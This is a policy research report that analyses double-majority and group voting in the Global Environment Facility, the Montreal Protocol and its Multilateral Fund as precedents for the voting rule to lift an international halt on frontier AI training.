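# Double-majority and group voting in the Global Environment Facility and the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, and their use for lifting an AI halt

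## Votes that need two majorities, and why they matter for an AI halt

An international halt on frontier AI would be an agreement among states to stop training AI systems above a set scale or capability. Research groups have already published drafts of such agreements. A halt agreement needs a rule for how it ends, because sooner or later a member would argue that safety research had caught up or that the halt cost too much. That member would then call for a lifting vote, which is a vote on whether to end or loosen the halt.

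Most compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems and the capacity they provide, is in a few countries. Frontier states host the leading AI developers and much of the world's compute, while non-frontier states, which are most of the world, do not. The two simplest voting rules each leave one of these groups unprotected. If every state has one vote, the non-frontier states can end or prolong the halt over the objections of the frontier states, whose companies would do the training. If votes are weighted by compute, the frontier states can end the halt whenever they agree among themselves.

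A concurrent majority is a voting rule under which a decision passes only if it wins two or more separate majorities, counted in different ways or in different groups. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, requires support from 60 percent of participating states and from states that provide 60 percent of total contributions. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, requires support from two-thirds of its executive committee, including a majority of the developing members and a majority of the developed members. Both bodies vote mainly on spending money, which is quite different from allowing a forbidden activity to resume.

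As of early October 2026, no international AI halt is in force. Calls to slow down have grown during the year, including from companies that build AI systems. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two governments would begin talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November. These talks are not negotiations over a halt, and *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the American president opposes restraint.

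### Ways of counting votes

Under unanimity every member must agree, so every member has a veto. Consensus is looser, in that members adopt a text without a vote if nobody objects. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, treats consensus as informal unanimity because a single dissenter can force a formal vote. But he finds it less obstructive than unanimity, since members share goals and the formal rules protect their vital interests if agreement breaks down. Lockwood Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but that many often decide by consensus. The formal rule still matters in those bodies because members can work out who would win a vote.

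A simple majority is more than half. A special majority is any higher threshold, such as three-fifths or two-thirds. For either one, the rule must also specify the total that the share is taken from. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) examines the difference between a majority of those present and voting and a majority of all members. Zamora points out that even a requirement of 80 percent of those voting is lenient if the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is a small part of the membership. With ten members and a quorum of six, five states could meet that requirement.

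Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. Zamora quotes the observation that it is most common where votes can be based on a single measurable quantity closely related to the organisation's main function. Development banks use capital or contributions, and commodity organisations use exports and imports. For an AI halt, the obvious quantity would be compute. States would first have to agree on how to measure it, and a state that bought more chips during the halt would gain votes on when to end the halt.

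Voting weight also differs from voting power, the ability to change a result. *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) gives the example of a committee of three whose members have 1, 3 and 3 votes. If a motion needs 4 of the 7 votes, any two members can pass it, so all three have equal power. If the threshold rises to 5, the member with one vote can never change the result, even though everyone's weight is the same as before.

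According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), Zamora's term "concurrent majorities" covers special majorities that several blocs must each reach. The research note's author calls it rough and partly drawn from conversations with language models. One main design counts the same votes twice, and the other sorts voters into groups and counts each group separately.

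O'Neill and Peleg call the double count "voting by count and account", and they found it in a legal ruling from seventeenth-century Moravia. In the Jewish community of Kremsier, forty of forty-five members (89 percent) had voted for one candidate for *shamash*, a synagogue official. The five opponents were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60 percent of the tithes. Long-standing custom required a candidate to win a majority of both people and money, and the forty asked Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal to set the custom aside as unfair and unworkable. He upheld it, so their candidate lost. He did so partly because the custom was established and partly because, in his view, those who would pay more for the official deserved a greater say.

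Modern bodies have used the same device with higher thresholds. The OPEC Special Fund, which oil exporters set up in 1976 to finance development elsewhere, required approval by two-thirds of members holding at least 70 percent of contributions. The GEF has a similar rule, which it calls a double weighted majority. Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) proposed that the International Monetary Fund adopt a double majority of states and weighted votes, to give developing countries more influence while still giving the large shareholders a say.

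In a passage that Forethought quotes from *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) call the design with separate groups "cameralism". States with similar interests are sorted into different bodies, and each body must approve a resolution. Bräuninger, in *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, formally defines a "joint majority" as a simple majority in every chamber of a committee whose chambers have no members in common. This report uses "group majorities" for the Multilateral Fund's version, which has two fixed groups of states and also requires an overall two-thirds majority.

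Parity, a weaker protection, gives two groups equal seats or equal collective weight, whatever their size or wealth. The African Development Fund, in Zamora's account, gave 1,000 votes to the African side and 1,000 to the developed countries that supplied most of the money. If such a body pools its votes and decides by simple majority, neither group can pass anything alone, but a united group needs only one vote from the other side. Under group majorities, it would need a majority of the other group.

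### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

Posner and Sykes explain the choice among these rules by two costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and exploitation costs fall on members whom the others outvote. A larger required majority raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can lose a vote. Unanimity removes the risk of being outvoted but makes decisions hardest to reach, and simple majority does roughly the reverse. Posner and Sykes conclude that all the major systems are unsatisfactory, and they attribute this more to the difficulty of the design problem than to the behaviour of great powers.

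A higher threshold does not always protect opponents better. In a formal analysis of majority rules, Dougherty considers a series of proposals that make some groups steadily better off at the expense of others. An early, mild proposal passes under a low threshold, but under a middling threshold the early proposals fail and a later one passes that harms the losers more. This could happen with an AI halt if frontier states kept redrafting a proposal to lift it, each time adding benefits that won over a few more states but left the remaining opponents worse off. Those opponents could then end up with a worse result under a moderately strict rule than under a lax one.

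When applied to a ban, the trade-off also leaves out a loss. Exploitation costs, as Posner and Sykes use the term, come from decisions that pass. But a state that wants to resume training also loses when a vote to lift the halt fails, because the halt continues at its companies' expense. Raising the threshold does not protect the state from that loss.

Separate chambers are an attempt to provide protection without requiring full unanimity. Bräuninger notes that every choice then needs approval from at least one more collective actor than it would in a single committee. He distinguishes major conflicts, where a policy works only if every side consents, from minor ones, which a majority can settle. Major conflicts arise when the issue is redistributive, trade-offs are unavailable and enforcement is weak. He hypothesizes that chambers do better than a single vote when each major conflict is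 between chambers, so that the groups must bargain over it, while majorities within each chamber settle the minor ones. Separate chambers also increase the risk of stalemate.

A halt meets Bräuninger's conditions fairly well on the frontier side, since it fails if the states that hold the chips refuse to comply. The case for a second chamber of non-frontier states rests more on legitimacy. O'Neill and Peleg argue that small states may look negligible individually but matter as a group, and that a world body needs their participation if others are to accept its decisions. Bräuninger's reasoning also raises a problem with the frontier group. If the United States and China sat in one chamber, a majority of that chamber could settle any dispute between them, as if it were minor.

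### A toy vote of ten states

To compare the rules, this example uses ten states that have agreed to a halt and now vote on lifting it, with no abstentions. Three are frontier states. A holds 45 percent of the group's compute, B holds 30 percent and C holds 11 percent. The other seven states hold 2 percent each. A blocking minority is the smallest set of voters whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. The last column of the table shows how many of the 1,024 possible combinations of votes would lift the halt.

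| Rule for lifting the halt | Smallest set that can pass it | Blocking minority | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All ten states | Any one state | 1 |
| Simple majority of states | Any six | Any five | 386 |
| Two-thirds of states | Any seven | Any four | 176 |
| Two-thirds of compute | A and B | A alone | 264 |
| Two-thirds of states and two-thirds of compute | A, B and any five others | A alone | 101 |
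| Two-thirds of states, plus a majority in each group | Seven states, with at least two frontier and four non-frontier | Any two frontier states | 151 |

If lifting the halt requires two-thirds of states, the seven non-frontier states can lift it against all three frontier states. If it requires two-thirds of compute, A and B can lift it against the other eight. Both double-majority rules prevent both outcomes. When compute is one of the counts, A can block a lifting vote alone, because the other nine states hold only 55 percent. When the frontier states vote as a group instead, B and C can outvote A. Under either rule, any four non-frontier states, which together hold 8 percent of the compute, can block a lifting vote.

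As the pass counts illustrate, adding a second majority test while keeping the first threshold fixed can make a proposal harder to pass but never easier. A set of states must meet both tests to win a concurrent majority, so the second test can remove winning sets but cannot create one. States that can defeat either test can block the proposal. This is true however likely each voting pattern is, so it still applies in real politics, where allies vote together and some patterns are more likely than others.

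How much harder a second majority makes it to pass a decision depends on the thresholds and on how unequal the weights are. O'Neill and Peleg think the founders of bodies with high double thresholds wanted to favour the status quo. When both thresholds are 50 percent, their calculations and their study of United Nations roll calls suggest only slightly more bias toward the status quo than under a simple majority. The effect is larger in the toy vote, where requiring more than half of the states and more than half of the compute cuts the number of passing vote patterns from 386 to 285. Compute is so concentrated there that the two counts often disagree.

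### The default, and the option of leaving

A voting rule that makes change harder protects the default, which is whatever happens if states make no decision. The default could be that the halt continues or that it ends. In the table, the halt continues until states vote to lift it, so any blocking minority of states can keep it in place.

Suppose instead that the agreement expires after three years unless the members renew it, and that renewal needs two-thirds of states and two-thirds of compute. The arithmetic is the same, but A can now end the halt alone by refusing to renew. Under group majorities, any two frontier states can do so, even if the other eight all want the halt to continue. A concurrent majority lets either side block a change from the default, but no voting rule can also let either side block the default itself, because the halt must either continue or end when they disagree.

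Supporters of a voting rule that favours one outcome by default need to justify that choice. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* makes this point about a three-fifths requirement for new public spending, which favours the decision not to spend. For a halt, one reason might be that members can correct a mistaken extension at the next vote, while the harm from a mistaken resumption could be permanent. Those who expect large benefits from advanced AI would answer that delay also does permanent harm, to people an earlier medical advance would have saved. The voting rule cannot settle this disagreement, but it determines which side must win the required majorities.

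All of this assumes that the losers accept the result. States can avoid being bound by a vote if they leave the agreement, object to the decision or never join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common where members decide by weighted or majority vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states against later changes of policy. Strong states can also refuse to fund what they were outvoted on. In 1966, Zamora reports, developing countries used their majority in the United Nations General Assembly to create a Capital Development Fund under their own control. Developed countries withheld their money, in part because of the proposed voting structure, and the fund failed. In the toy vote, State A needs the agreement of at least six other states, four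 of them without frontier developers, to lift the halt under either double rule, but if the agreement has an exit clause, it may only need to give notice to leave.

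## The Montreal Protocol: from votes weighted by consumption to majorities in two groups

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The first list held five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigeration, air conditioning, plastics and aerosol sprays, and three halons, used to put out fires. Each member state, or party, must keep its production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports) below set limits. The original schedule froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year, called Article 5 parties, could delay every step by ten years. According to the Stimson Center's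 *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the parties have since amended the Protocol five times.

### Votes weighted by consumption

The negotiators expected the science to change, so they provided two ways of changing the controls. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals already listed and needs no ratification. Under the original Article 2(9), printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the parties first had to seek consensus on an adjustment. If that failed, the adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties that voted, and that majority had to account for "at least fifty per cent of the total consumption of the controlled substances".

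This was a concurrent majority that counted the same votes twice, once by state and once by use of the regulated chemicals. Countries that used more of the chemicals had more weight in the second count and more to lose from a tighter limit. Weighting votes by compute would follow the same principle, so the 1987 version of Article 2(9) is the closest precedent.

Consumption also counted at two other points in the treaty. The Protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Under Article 2(4), the cut to 50 percent would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for two-thirds of all the parties' CFC consumption, decided otherwise.

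Article 2(4) closely resembles a vote to lift a halt. The cut would take effect unless the states that wanted to cancel it won both majorities. The consumption threshold was two-thirds, instead of the one-half required for an ordinary adjustment. The parties never used the clause, because they replaced the whole schedule in 1990, eight years before the cut was due.

### Who could block an adjustment

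The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the Protocol's secretariat, published each party's 1986 consumption as a share of the world total in its *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991). Article 2(9) counted only the parties' consumption, so the table shows recalculated shares of the parties' combined total.

| Party or group | 1986 consumption (tonnes) | Share of the parties' total |
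|---|---|---|
| United States | 330,094 | 30.3% |
| European Economic Community (12 states) | 317,890 | 29.2% |
| Japan | 132,320 | 12.1% |
| Soviet Union | 126,884 | 11.6% |
| Other developed parties | 115,593 | 10.6% |
| All developing-country parties | 66,486 | 6.1% |

Blocking an adjustment through the consumption test took more than half of total consumption, so no party could do it alone. The United States and the European Community could do it together, with 59 percent. If one of them wanted the adjustment, the other could still block it with the help of both Japan and the Soviet Union. The developing countries had almost no influence on this test. They accounted for only 6 percent of consumption, so the developed parties could meet it even if every developing country voted against.

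Developing countries had more influence on the count of states. In May 1991 the Protocol had 70 member states, of which UNEP classed 38 as developing. If all 70 voted, an adjustment needed 47 votes, so the 32 developed states needed the support of at least 15 developing states. Developing countries could therefore already block new controls, but only if at least 24 of them voted against.

The weights were also less certain than they appear in the table. Article 2(9) did not specify which year's consumption would count. It referred to "total consumption", while Article 2(4) used the "calculated level", which multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its power to destroy ozone. Under that measure, one tonne of the halon used in fixed fire-fighting systems counted as ten tonnes of the most common CFCs. The parties did not settle which measure to use for votes under Article 2(9).

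The data had gaps too. Several parties had sent UNEP incomplete figures, six developing countries reported that they had no data, and others had not answered. The Soviet Union had supplied its numbers as data for 1990, and UNEP entered them under 1986 while it waited for an explanation. More than a tenth of the voting weight was therefore based on figures that might be for the wrong year. This did no harm because nobody had to count the shares in a vote, but in a close vote every party would have had a reason to dispute them.

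A successful phase-out also eliminates the consumption that gives votes their weight. If votes had been weighted by current consumption, developed countries would have lost influence as they complied, while Article 5 parties, which had ten more years to act, would have held a growing share of a shrinking total. A fixed base year avoids this, but it preserves the influence of countries that were large users long ago. Weights based on compute would require the same choice between current and base-year figures if a halt lasted for many years.

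### What the parties traded in London

By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, they agreed that the original cuts were too weak. Most developed countries wanted to end CFC production altogether. They also needed countries outside the treaty to join, since new factories there could undo the cuts elsewhere. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, told the meeting that a hundred UN members had not yet joined. Two of them, he added, had more than a third of the world's people between them. He meant China and India, which attended without a vote.

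The developing countries that were already parties could add very little toward the consumption test for passing an adjustment. UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption of Substances* (1990), prepared for the meeting, put their 1986 consumption at 50,381 tonnes, less than 5 percent of the 1,052,033 tonnes for all parties.

A proposal to change this had come up in Geneva in November 1989. According to UNEP's *Report of the Legal Drafting Group* (1989), it kept both existing tests and added a third, the support of two-thirds of the Article 5 parties present and voting. Its proponents wanted "a more balanced decision making mechanism". The lawyers replied that a third test would make decisions harder to adopt, and suggested that deleting the consumption test, which would have left a two-thirds vote of states, might achieve the same balance.

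In London, the parties combined parts of both ideas and replaced the consumption test with two group tests. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) requires the winning two-thirds to include more than half of the Article 5 parties that vote and more than half of the other parties that vote. Developing countries got less than the separate two-thirds proposed in Geneva, but developed countries lost the test that had favoured the largest users among them.

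It is only partly clear who pressed for the change. The lawyers in Geneva did not name the proponents, and UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) attributes no statement on the voting clause to any delegation. Developing countries were the obvious beneficiaries, so they, or states speaking for them, probably asked for it. The report covers their other demands at length. Several delegations wanted more money and technology before they would commit to the deadlines. One representative complained that CFC quotas were turning investors away and that developing countries were being asked to cut to a level 70 percent below that of developed countries.

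The voting clause was part of a larger deal. The developed countries agreed to a new Multilateral Fund that would pay the extra costs of compliance, and Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Technology transfer was harder to settle. Several delegations wanted fair prices, and one developing country wanted the technology free. On 28 June, the day before the meeting ended, Tolba circulated *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), a draft that committed each party to take "every practicable step" to see that the best substitutes reached Article 5 parties quickly. The Stimson Center reports that India feared dependence on foreign technology, while developed countries worried about their companies' intellectual property.

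The amendment also recognised that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the promised money and technology arriving. If an Article 5 party could not meet its limits because these had not arrived, it could notify the secretariat, and the procedure for punishing non-compliance would be suspended until the parties had met. The parties would decide how to respond by the same procedure they used for decisions about the Fund.

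In return, the parties agreed to end the use of the listed CFCs and halons by 2000, except for essential uses of halons, and to add carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs to the controlled substances. After the meeting adopted the package by consensus, India's representative said that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She promised to recommend that her government sign it, and China's representative promised to recommend ratification.

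Neither China nor India singled out the voting rule, and the Stimson Center credits their joining mainly to the Fund and the threat of trade restrictions. The group majorities probably mattered less as an inducement to join than as security for the rest of the bargain. A country that accepted limits in exchange for help would want some assurance that the others could not later outvote it and tighten those limits. China and India also had influence that did not come from any voting rule, because they could stay outside the treaty and keep producing ozone-depleting substances.

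### How the new rule moved the veto

The table shows the effect of the change for the 70 member states of May 1991. It assumes that every state votes, and it uses UNEP's division into 38 developing and 32 developed states. The actual Article 5 group was somewhat smaller, because a few developing countries consumed too much per person to qualify.

| | Rule of 1987 | Rule of 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed overall | 47 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
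| Additional test | Half of consumption | 20 developing and 17 developed states |
| Refusals by developing states that block | 24 | 19 |
| Refusals by developed states that block | 24, or any set with more than half of consumption | 16 |

The developing countries gained moderately, since blocking an adjustment now took 19 of them instead of 24. The largest consumers lost much more. The United States and the twelve members of the European Community had been able to block any adjustment through their consumption. They made up 13 of the 32 developed states, so they now needed three more to block one. The developed countries kept a veto as a group, but within the group small users such as Iceland and Liechtenstein had the same voting weight as the United States.

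As in the ten-state example, a group rule protects the largest users only to the extent that the rest of their group agrees with them. The risk of their being outvoted was tolerable in 1990 because the developed countries mostly wanted faster cuts.

The result of a group vote also depends on how countries are divided between the groups. The Protocol divided them by a formula, and one developing country outside the treaty complained in London that its consumption per person left it awkwardly placed between the two sets of obligations. Trinidad and Tobago's representative raised a different objection, pointing out that environmental change particularly threatened small islands and low-lying countries. He hoped that decision-making bodies would one day represent them explicitly. The two groups reflected wealth and past use, and the states most exposed to harm had no separate group.

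### Adjustments bind the states that lose

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Under Article 2(9)(d), it takes effect six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty, notifies the parties, unless the decision sets another date. The London adjustments came into force in March 1991. The London Amendment, which added the new chemicals and the new voting rule, needed ratification and took effect in 1992.

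The original treaty leaves a dissatisfied state few ways out. Article 18 forbids reservations, by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. A party may withdraw, but only after an initial four years and with a year's notice. Article 4 would then require the remaining parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from it, as from any other state outside the Protocol. These rules made a lost vote much harder to escape than in most international bodies, and they help explain why the parties cared who could pass an adjustment.

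It is less clear whether an adjustment can loosen a limit as well as tighten one. Article 2(9) refers to "further adjustments and reductions", which suggests that an adjustment need not be a reduction. It also allows the parties to revise the value assigned to a chemical's power to destroy ozone, and a lower value would let a country use more of that chemical under the same limit. But Article 2(4) set a stricter test for cancelling the 50 percent cut. That test would have served little purpose if the parties could cancel the cut under Article 2(9) with votes representing only half of consumption.

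The London adjustments loosened one step. Under the 1987 schedule, CFC consumption had to fall to 80 percent of the 1986 level in July 1993. The new schedule dropped this cut and kept the freeze until January 1995, when the limit fell to 50 percent. For eighteen months, the parties could use more than the original treaty allowed. But this was part of a package that was far stricter overall and that nobody voted against, so it is weak evidence that an outvoted minority would have to accept a relaxation with no stricter measures attached.

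Article 2(10) required the amendment procedure for removing a chemical from the list, and the Legal Drafting Group read this as meaning the full procedure. Repealing the controls on a chemical would therefore need ratification by governments, whereas the parties could change a date or a percentage through the adjustment power.

The parties have never had to test the extent of their powers with a vote. The consumption rule was in force from 1989 until 1992, and a United Nations handbook records adjustments at only two meetings up to the end of that year, the second and the fourth. The second, in London, decided by consensus, and the fourth took place after the new rule had replaced the old one. There is no record of the parties formally using the group majorities either. In 2007, for example, they agreed by consensus to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that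 had replaced many CFCs. The possibility of a vote acts as a threat, but its effect on what states accept by consensus is hard to measure.

### Permission to use a banned chemical

The Protocol's phase-outs allowed some exceptions. In London, the parties agreed to ban halons from 2000 except for what was "necessary to satisfy essential uses for which no adequate alternatives are available". They would decide by January 1993 which uses qualified, and review the list at later meetings. Any use they did not approve would be banned by default.

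An earlier draft would have let each country define its own essential uses, subject to the other parties' approval. The Legal Drafting Group warned that this would require continual consultation just to establish whether a country was complying. Another draft capped the exempted amount, but the final text included no cap.

In 1992 the parties extended essential-use exemptions to CFCs and defined "essential". The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there had to be no feasible alternative. A country applied for a stated quantity, an expert panel assessed the request, and the parties decided. The main beneficiaries were makers of asthma inhalers, who needed time to develop and license versions without CFCs. The quantities fell as new inhalers reached the market, and the system caused comparatively little conflict.

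Methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil and stored crops, was a harder case. Developed countries had to stop using it in 2005 except for quarantine, pre-shipment treatment of goods, and "critical uses". The test for a critical use was looser than the test for an essential use. A country could qualify by showing that going without the chemical would significantly disrupt the market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

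For 2005, the United States asked for about 9,900 tonnes, or 39 percent of what it had used in 1991. The limit for developed countries in 2003 and 2004 was 30 percent, so the request would have allowed American growers more in the first year of the ban than in the last year before it. The European Union and others objected, and the parties' meeting in Nairobi in November 2003 ended without agreement.

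An extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004 settled the dispute. It granted eleven countries a total of about 13,400 tonnes for 2005. The United States received about 8,900 tonnes, which was nine-tenths of its request and 35 percent of its 1991 level. New production and imports could supply no more than 30 percent of the 1991 level, which kept new supply within the previous limit, and the rest had to come from stockpiles.

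The exemptions fell under the general rules of procedure rather than the group majorities, because the exemption clauses leave the matter to a decision of the parties and name no special majority. Under those rules, if consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide a matter of substance, without separate majorities of developed and developing countries. By 2004 the Article 5 parties made up well over two-thirds of the membership, so on paper they could have granted or refused the exemptions on their own.

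There is no known case of the parties voting on an exemption, and they settled the methyl bromide dispute by consensus. The United States was in a weak formal position, since it had one vote and faced a complete ban if the meeting failed. It still got most of what it wanted, most likely because the other parties did not want to find out whether the largest user would comply with a refusal. A frontier state asking for an exception to an AI halt would have the same advantage, whatever majorities the agreement required.

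## The Multilateral Fund's executive committee

Under the London bargain, developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, and Article 5 parties receive grants from it for their extra costs of compliance. The Fund's listed activities include closing chemical plants, converting factories, setting up national ozone offices, and training technicians and customs officers. Four agencies carry out most of the work: UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. A donor may spend up to 20 percent of its contribution on projects it arranges directly with a developing country.

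The parties as a whole decide every three years how much money the Fund will have, and a fourteen-member executive committee decides how to spend it. Under its terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex X*, the committee sets the criteria for funding, divides the budget among the agencies, and approves national programmes and the larger projects. It also hears complaints from developing countries about decisions on smaller projects, and checks each year whether the donors' direct projects should count toward their contributions. The Multilateral Fund reports that the committee approved $111.3 million at its 98th meeting for work in 93 countries and for two wider programmes.

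### Seven seats for each group

The committee has seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from the other parties. Each group chooses its own members, and the Meeting of the Parties endorses them. The seats are split equally even though Article 5 parties outnumber the others by about three to one among the Protocol's 198 parties.

The chair alternates between the groups every year, and the vice-chair always comes from the other group. Under the committee's rules of procedure (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex VI*), the Fund's secretariat prepares the provisional agenda in agreement with both the chair and the vice-chair. Each group therefore has some influence over the agenda as well as the committee's decisions.

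The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, a campaign group's briefing for plastics treaty negotiators, describes how the Article 5 seats are further divided by region. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two seats each, and the seventh rotates among those three regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

In 2025 the Article 5 members were Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho and Togo. The other seven members were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States. A newer list, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, has Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico as the Article 5 members, and Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States as the other seven. The rotating seat seems to have passed from Kyrgyzstan to Latin America.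 China, one of the largest producers of the controlled chemicals, is not on the newer list and so has no vote in that committee.

### Ten votes, including four from each group

The committee must first seek consensus. If it has exhausted "all efforts at consensus", it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that these include a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the others. When all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four of the seven in each group.

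| Votes in favour, by group | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 4 | 11 | Passes |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | Fails, because three is not a majority of seven |
| 6 and 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 and 4 | 9 | Fails, because it has fewer than ten votes |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | Fails, because it has fewer than ten votes |

Four members of one group can therefore block a decision, as can any five members of the committee. Four opponents split between the groups cannot block it, because the remaining ten votes include at least four from each group.

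The group test blocks few combinations of votes that the two-thirds threshold would allow. Since the groups are the same size, a two-thirds majority of ten must include at least three members from each. The group test requires four, so it changes the result only when all seven members of one group and exactly three of the other support a proposal. Of the 16,384 ways fourteen members can vote yes or no, 1,471 produce ten or more votes in favour, and only 70 of those fail the group test. Most of the protection comes from combining equal seats with the two-thirds threshold. But the 70 patterns may be more common in practice than their number suggests, since in each of them one group is united and has won over part of the other.

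Under the 2025 membership, a proposal for more generous funding rules could have won ten votes, from all seven Article 5 members plus Canada, Japan and the United States, and still failed if Belgium, Italy, Lithuania and Sweden opposed it. Those four countries all belong to the European Union, so the EU could have blocked any decision that year if its members voted together. The newer list has only three EU members, who would need another ally. The United States is on both lists and can block a decision only with three others from its own group or four others from the committee as a whole. No region ever has more than three Article 5 seats, so members from at least two regions must vote together to block a decision within that group.

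Abstentions can lower the number of votes a proposal needs, so a member who opposes a proposal can help it pass by abstaining instead of voting against it. Where the committee has no rule of its own, it follows the rules of the Meeting of the Parties, and in usual United Nations practice a member who abstains does not count as voting. If one of the four opponents in the failed vote of seven and three abstains, their group splits three to three and the proposal still fails. If two abstain, the group is three to two in favour, and the proposal passes with ten of the twelve votes cast. The vote of five and four needs only one abstention among its five opponents to pass, because nine votes out of thirteen is just over two-thirds.

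The committee's rule is unclear about how abstentions by Article 5 members count. In the 1990 version of Article 2(9), the words "present and voting" follow the mention of each group, but in the committee's rule they appear only at the end, after the developed countries. Read literally, the rule might require four Article 5 votes even if some Article 5 members abstained. The Environmental Investigation Agency paraphrases it as applying to those present and voting in both groups, which is probably what the parties meant.

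The committee cannot change these majorities by itself. It can amend its rules of procedure by the same vote, but the Meeting of the Parties must endorse the change. The voting rule is also in the terms of reference, which only the parties can revise. They have revised them on lesser matters. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/11*, for example, lets the committee choose between two and three meetings a year.

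Two newer funds also divide board seats equally or nearly equally between the two groups, but they don't count each group's votes separately. The Green Climate Fund finances climate projects in developing countries, and the Loss and Damage Fund helps them deal with harm from climate change. If consensus fails, a decision in either fund needs the votes of four-fifths of the board members present and voting. The table uses the Environmental Investigation Agency's description of each fund and assumes that every member votes.

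| Fund | Seats (developed and developing) | Votes needed | Developed members that a united developing group must win | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | 7 and 7 | 10, with 4 from each group | 4 of 7 | 4 from one group |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 and 12 | 20 | 8 of 12 | Any 5 |
| Loss and Damage Fund | 12 and 14 | 21 | 7 of 12 | Any 6 |

A high overall threshold on an evenly divided board gives each side a veto without counting the groups separately. But it also lets a few members with unrelated objections block something that most of both groups want. On the Green Climate Fund's board, five of the 24 members can do this.

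### Consensus in practice

The committee is not known to have held a formal vote. The *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations, gives some support for this. In November 2025 the parties failed to confirm the members of the Implementation Committee, a separate body that deals with non-compliance, and they called an extraordinary meeting for July 2026. The Protocol's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, hoped the meeting would not have to vote, which the Bulletin noted "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The parties approved the members by acclamation. The remark was about the Protocol in general, so it is weaker evidence about the Fund's committee.

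The Environmental Investigation Agency says that votes in funds of this kind "very rarely take place, but are an essential driver of consensus". For example, if seven Article 5 members and four donors support a proposal, the other three donors would lose a vote, so they have a reason to compromise before anyone calls one. The size of this effect is hard to measure, as it is for adjustments to the Protocol.

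The dispute over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) shows how slow this can be. HFCs are coolants that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to phase them down in the Kigali Amendment of 2016 and asked the committee to draft guidelines within a year on what the Fund would pay for. The guidelines had to say which costs were eligible and how much a country could claim for each kilogram of HFCs it gave up, so almost every line affected how much donors would pay and recipients would get.

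The committee missed the deadline by years. In the meantime it paid for a limited number of factory conversions, partly to find out what they cost, and dealt with other parts of the guidelines separately. It did not settle the funding for equipment servicing, which matters most to countries with few factories, until 2023.

Money reached developing countries while parts of the policy were still undecided. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), first-stage HFC plans had been approved in 91 countries by October 2026, with total funding of $174.5 million. At its 98th meeting, the committee was still deciding on a strategic approach for later plans. The cost guidelines are due for review in 2028, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates were already discussing in July 2026 how the review should treat countries that use very small amounts. Cuba argued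 that these countries bear higher fixed costs relative to the amounts involved.

The procedure suits this kind of settlement. Unfinished items go onto the next meeting's agenda unless the committee decides otherwise, and until the members agree, the Fund by default does not pay. This hurts recipients first, but donors also lose, since the phase-down they want depends partly on the money. Members who disagree about a price can also settle on a figure in between, which would be harder if the question were whether to allow an activity at all.

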